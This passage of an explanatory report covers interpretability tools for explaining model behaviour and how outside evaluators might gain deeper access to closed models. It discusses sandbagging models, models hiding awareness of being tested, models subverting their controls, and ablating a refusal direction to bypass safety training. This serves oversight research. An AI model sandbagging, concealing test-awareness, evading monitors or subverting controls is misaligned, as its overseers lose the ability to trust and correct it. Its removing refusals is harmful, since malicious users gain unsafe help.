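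Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into 1,294 test questions about Gemma. Each question is whether a particular edit would change how often a particular behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15. A language model estimated the probability of a yes, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and up to five uses of one white-box tool. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates, where random guessing would score 0.5.

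| Predicting model | Conversation alone | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and for a model that reasons before answering. Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. The research team includes developers of activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so inexperience with the tools probably doesn't explain the result.

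The tools did influence the predictions. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer, so Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the natural language autoencoder's explanations mentioned famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases, an explanation correctly showed that Gemma was repeating a memorized association. Overall, because of the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 was more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

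The explanations usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the questions came with an explanation stating that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar problem in earlier tests of tools that describe activations. On some tasks, the describing model did just as well when given the original text instead of activations.

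Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools have done better on planted behaviours. A planted secret leaves traces in the activations, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong in the conversation. When Gemma misreads a function, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of many ordinary features mattered. *Pando*'s results for activation-reading tools fit this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, which measure influence more directly, so it is unknown whether they would help with natural behaviour.

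Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how useful natural language autoencoders are for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used one to help trace Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian to badly translated training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of that behaviour, but no activations, and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 included the right one among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. They got similar results for three other published cases. However, listing possible causes is easier than identifying the right one.

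Self-explanations did no better than the white-box tools. When two Qwen models explained their own unexpected behaviour, the explanations did not help other models answer the test questions. Mayne and colleagues had found the opposite, but their models were explaining decisions based on a short list of facts. Naming the deciding fact in a patient's record is presumably easier than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

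An API customer could answer all of these test questions by making the prompt edit and sampling new replies. The investigating agent's share of that work cost only about $1 to $2 per behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues therefore present their test as a stand-in for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model's answer changed because it was aware of being tested but didn't mention it. Their results are a reason to trust activation-reading tools less on those questions, but they don't prove that the tools fail there.

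## Giving outside investigators deeper access

Prompting alone can't settle some questions about a closed model, such as whether it changed its answer because it suspected a test but didn't say so. A company can give outsiders access to one part of the system at a time, which lets them study these questions without getting the weights.

### Between an API and a copy of the weights

The table lists six arrangements, roughly in order of depth, and what each would add to a study of refusal directions or persona vectors.

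| Access | Refusal-direction study | Persona-vector study |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Shows where in its reasoning a model settles on refusing, but gives no direction | Lets a judge score the reasoning as well as the reply, but gives no vector |
| Fine-tuning | Tests how easily further training removes refusals | Tests whether a dataset instils the trait |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Separates the model's refusals from a filter's | May show traits that safety training hides |
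| Activations, read only | Gives candidate directions and a score for each prompt | Gives candidate vectors and a score for each reply |
| A steerable endpoint | Tests whether refusals depend on a candidate | Finds the best layer and tests whether the vector changes the trait |
| Running any program on the company's premises | Adds gradient searches for further directions | Adds steering during fine-tuning |

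METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the full raw reasoning. But for many experiments, evaluators must also be able to edit the reasoning. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning passages short and had the model continue, and Apollo Research and OpenAI deleted or inserted remarks about testing.

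Fine-tuning restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in the contest described earlier. Fine-tuning would also let outside investigators check whether an open model's ranking of training data holds for a closed model.

A version with fewer safeguards might be the same model without its filters, or a "helpful-only" model that the company never trained to refuse. Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, argues that such versions can reveal tendencies that safety training suppresses but doesn't remove. An investigator who could also see activations could test Zhao and colleagues' account, which implies that a helpful-only model should still represent a bomb request as harmful but lack the later refusal signal. However, a helpful-only model has different weights from the released one, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence of what customers will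 see.

A company can let an investigator read activations without sharing much data. To repeat the search of Arditi and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, an investigator needs activations for 256 instructions at five tokens and 32 layers. The company could average these and return only the 160 difference vectors. At 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, the vectors take up about 1.3 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. The company could return even less by keeping the vectors and reporting only each new prompt's score x·u. That would be enough for monitoring, but the investigator would have to trust the company's calculations.

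Computing persona vectors takes more activations because the procedure averages over whole replies. Llama 3 8B produces 32 activations per token, or about 0.26 megabytes. Saving all of them takes 260 megabytes for a 1,000-token reply and 52 gigabytes for 200 such replies. If the company averages the activations over each reply as the model writes it, the total falls to 52 megabytes.

Read-only access to activations can only suggest candidate causes of a behaviour, which an investigator then has to test by steering or ablation. A steerable endpoint would let outsiders steer a model without holding its weights. They would send a prompt, a vector, a layer and a strength, and get back the steered reply. An endpoint that could only add one vector at one layer would be enough for half of the 2024 refusal study, since the other half ablated the direction at every layer and token. The endpoint would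 also have to accept random vectors, because without them an investigator can't tell the effect of a sycophancy vector from the effect of disturbing the activations at all, as the results for Qwen 3 32B showed.

Apollo Research makes a narrower request: if a company has built vectors that make its model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to run the model with equivalent steering. The company could offer this as a switch, with no way to upload other vectors. A switch is much safer to provide than uploads, but it only lets outsiders repeat the company's experiment with the same vector. An evaluator would need other vectors to find out whether that one also weakens the model's ability to recognize misuse, as Anthropic suspected in Claude Opus 4.6.

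The last row of the table corresponds to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

### Costs and safeguards

Misuse is the most immediate danger. Ablating one direction in a model's activations can make it largely stop refusing, so a steerable endpoint that allowed ablation would let any malicious customer bypass a closed model's safety training. Access to fine-tuning or helpful-only versions carries the same risk. Even a company that kept its weights perfectly secure would have to choose who may use the endpoint and log what they do.

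Theft and loss of trade secrets are separate worries. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that outside access can put trade secrets and a company's controls against misuse at risk, and that an API between researcher and company reduces both risks. The danger depends on what the API returns. A single difference vector reveals the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish for gpt-3.5-turbo. Full reasoning text is more valuable to a rival, who could train a model on it.

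The NTIA report also lists risks to other people. Evaluators might expose personal data, and researchers might face claims that they broke copyright law or a company's terms of service. Some commenters to the agency proposed a safe harbour from such claims for research on AI risks.

Deeper access also requires engineering, because companies build their serving systems to turn text into text for many customers at once. Recording or changing activations requires separate software that the company must maintain for every new model. A company that already steers its own models in safety tests has done part of this work, so giving outsiders access mostly adds security and support work.

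Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The company can keep the weights on its own machines and have auditors run their analyses through an API designed for the purpose. Auditors can also work in a secure environment on the company's premises. Confidentiality agreements can bind them, with penalties for breaches, as in other industries where auditors see sensitive information. These safeguards suit different kinds of access. For example, a contract does little against a hacker who breaks into an auditor's laptop, but it can deter an auditor from telling a rival how many layers a model has.

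Evaluators also have confidential information to protect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing, with safeguards for both evaluators and proprietary data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a held-out test set, which loses its value once the developer can train on it. An evaluator who runs everything on the developer's machines risks giving the developer that access.

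One technical answer is to run the test in an environment that neither side can see into. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs benchmarks on proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. A benchmark needs only the model's outputs, but in principle the same kind of environment could run a probe and release only its scores. This would suit a fixed analysis much better than exploratory work, in which the researcher looks at one result before deciding what to try next.

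No safeguard of this sort addresses the evaluator's dependence on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

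An evaluator who relies on the company for access can lose it after an unwelcome report, whether or not anyone paid for the work. The risk is greater for white-box research, because only the company can provide a closed model's activations, while an outsider who loses API access can usually open another account.

### The European code and the demand for parity

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on systemic risk require developers of models that pose such risks to run state-of-the-art evaluations. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under Appendix 3.4 of the Code includes reasoning text and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits.

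That provision is about a developer's own staff, who could presumably get activations anyway. The Code is vaguer about outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that it calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. A developer could therefore give its own team gradients and an outside team only a chat interface, and argue that both arrangements comply.

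In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, proposed to close this gap with a rule of parity. External evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the company's internal evaluations relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo Research suggests governments could adopt the rule through guidelines on the Code or their requirements when buying AI systems.

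The best reason to give outside investigators the same access as a company's own researchers is that they otherwise can't check the company's white-box claims. Anthropic, for example, subtracted test-awareness vectors from Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and published the results. Those results have at least two explanations, and an outsider with only API access can't run the experiment that would distinguish between them.

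A parity rule on its own would reward companies for doing less white-box testing, because a company that never looked at its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them. To avoid this, Apollo Research and AVERI also ask for a fixed minimum of access, which matters more than the parity rule. The minimum consists of raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations.

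Deeper access also needs more justification. Apollo Research argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in outputs. This is plausible, but the contests described earlier give it limited support. In AuditBench, white-box tools did not help with models that had received the stronger training against confession. The case is stronger for fine-tuning access, given the sandbagging results, and for access to raw reasoning, at least while models still write down what influences them. Apollo Research conducts such evaluations for a living and would benefit from the access it recommends, though this doesn't affect whether its argument is right.

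### METR at Anthropic

Later in 2026, the largest companies began to bring in outside evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

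Employee-like access could include activations and steering, since Anthropic's own researchers use both, but it is unclear whether it does. The high-access work that METR published in November concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Studying that question mainly requires internal data and documents, and findings from activations, such as a refusal direction, would be of little use.

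The terms on publication have changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that predated the announcement, and it assessed only one internal document. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

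So METR gained a stronger right to publish but published less of what it relied on. The two reviews covered different subjects, but the pattern makes sense, because an evaluator with more access will base more of its conclusions on information the company wants to protect. White-box findings would have the same problem, because details such as a model's width or the layer where a direction appears are trade secrets.

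METR could at least say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Anthropic did not remove that conclusion.

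### Four evaluators at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The table lists what each organization may examine, mostly as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Described as studying model internals? |
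|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged | no |
| METR | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with transcripts and monitoring records from that run | no |
| Transluce | A handful of models with raw reasoning, some internal alignment tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | no |
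| Goodfire | Training runs and model internals, using its own interpretability platform | yes |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An investigator who can run any program on a checkpoint has white-box access to it. METR will only be able to sample text from checkpoints, so its access will be black-box, although checkpoints are unusually interesting models to sample. Apollo Research will also receive tools and compute for independent testing, which may allow some work on activations, but OpenAI doesn't promise any in its description.

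The first three evaluators therefore get mostly outside-the-box access plus full reasoning text. This is very useful, as the contests with searchable training data showed. Transcripts from a large training run may also contain rare failures that an outsider would need millions of queries to see. But an evaluator can't compute a persona vector from transcripts, and transcripts won't show that a model suspected it was being tested if it never wrote that down.

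That limit affects one of the questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the controls on them. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Monitoring records may answer the last question if the reasoning appears in the text. Otherwise, the team would need activations or some other way to find out what the monitors had missed.

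Goodfire is the exception, since its interpretability researchers will analyse internals directly. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training and make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The description fits, and it means that Goodfire has the deepest access to internals of any of the evaluators but the least clearly defined duty to tell the public whether the models are safe.

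Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, but their access will not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs, but they take no payment. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and received. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

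Six weeks is not long. Charnock and colleagues count time, along with access and information, among the things external evaluators often lack.

All four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, though not because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that it declined.

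Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

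Von Arx is right about the gap between the promise and the pilot. For studying a model's behaviour, though, access to activations matters more than access to employees' messages, and the critics quoted by NPR don't mention that activations are missing. Evaluators should ask for the messages first if they want to know whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but a steerable endpoint or permission to fine-tune would be more useful for finding out whether a model conceals something.

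### Findings that others can check

Even full access establishes nothing unless evaluators use it to produce convincing evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and asks how to ensure that outside evaluators produce useful results. For example, the blue team in the sandbagging contest with model organisms could look inside the models but still misjudged most of them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

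Apollo Research proposes to resolve the conflict between secrecy and publicity by having an independent third party review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. This resembles a financial audit, where the public sees the auditor's opinion but not the ledgers. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can, but argues that evaluators can develop expertise in detecting scheming and apply it at several companies.

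Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If an evaluator's verdict rests on judgement that nobody else can inspect, other researchers can't learn from it or develop standards.

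Cotra's objection applies especially to white-box findings. An activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder gave different estimates of how often Opus 4.6 recognized the blackmail test, so an auditor who reported only a conclusion could have reached a different one depending on the tool. Apollo Research's approach is good enough for questions such as whether a filter was running on a given day, because any competent person who saw the records would agree on the answer.

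The reporting standards evaluators have adopted so far mostly cover the conditions of their work. Transluce will document its conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research calls its right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. METR discloses redactions as described above. These practices let readers judge how much an evaluator could see, but not whether a vector measures what its name suggests.

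A report on internals should include the details that mattered in the experiments on open models. It should explain how the evaluators chose the two sets of texts, how many layers and candidate vectors they tried, and how the chosen vector scored on texts that weren't used to select it. It should also give the effect of random vectors of the same length and the rate of false alarms on ordinary conversations. If a tool found nothing, the report should include the tool's success rate on a version of the model with a planted behaviour. Otherwise "no sign of deception" may only mean that the tool doesn't work on this model.

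Companies could allow most of this without giving away much. An AUROC or a false-alarm rate doesn't help a rival build a model. Evaluators can report a layer's position as a rough fraction of the model's depth, and they can publish their code with results from an open-weight model, so that anyone can rerun it. Results on the closed model are harder to verify. A second evaluator, preferably one the company did not choose, could run the same code in the same environment and publish whether the numbers matched.
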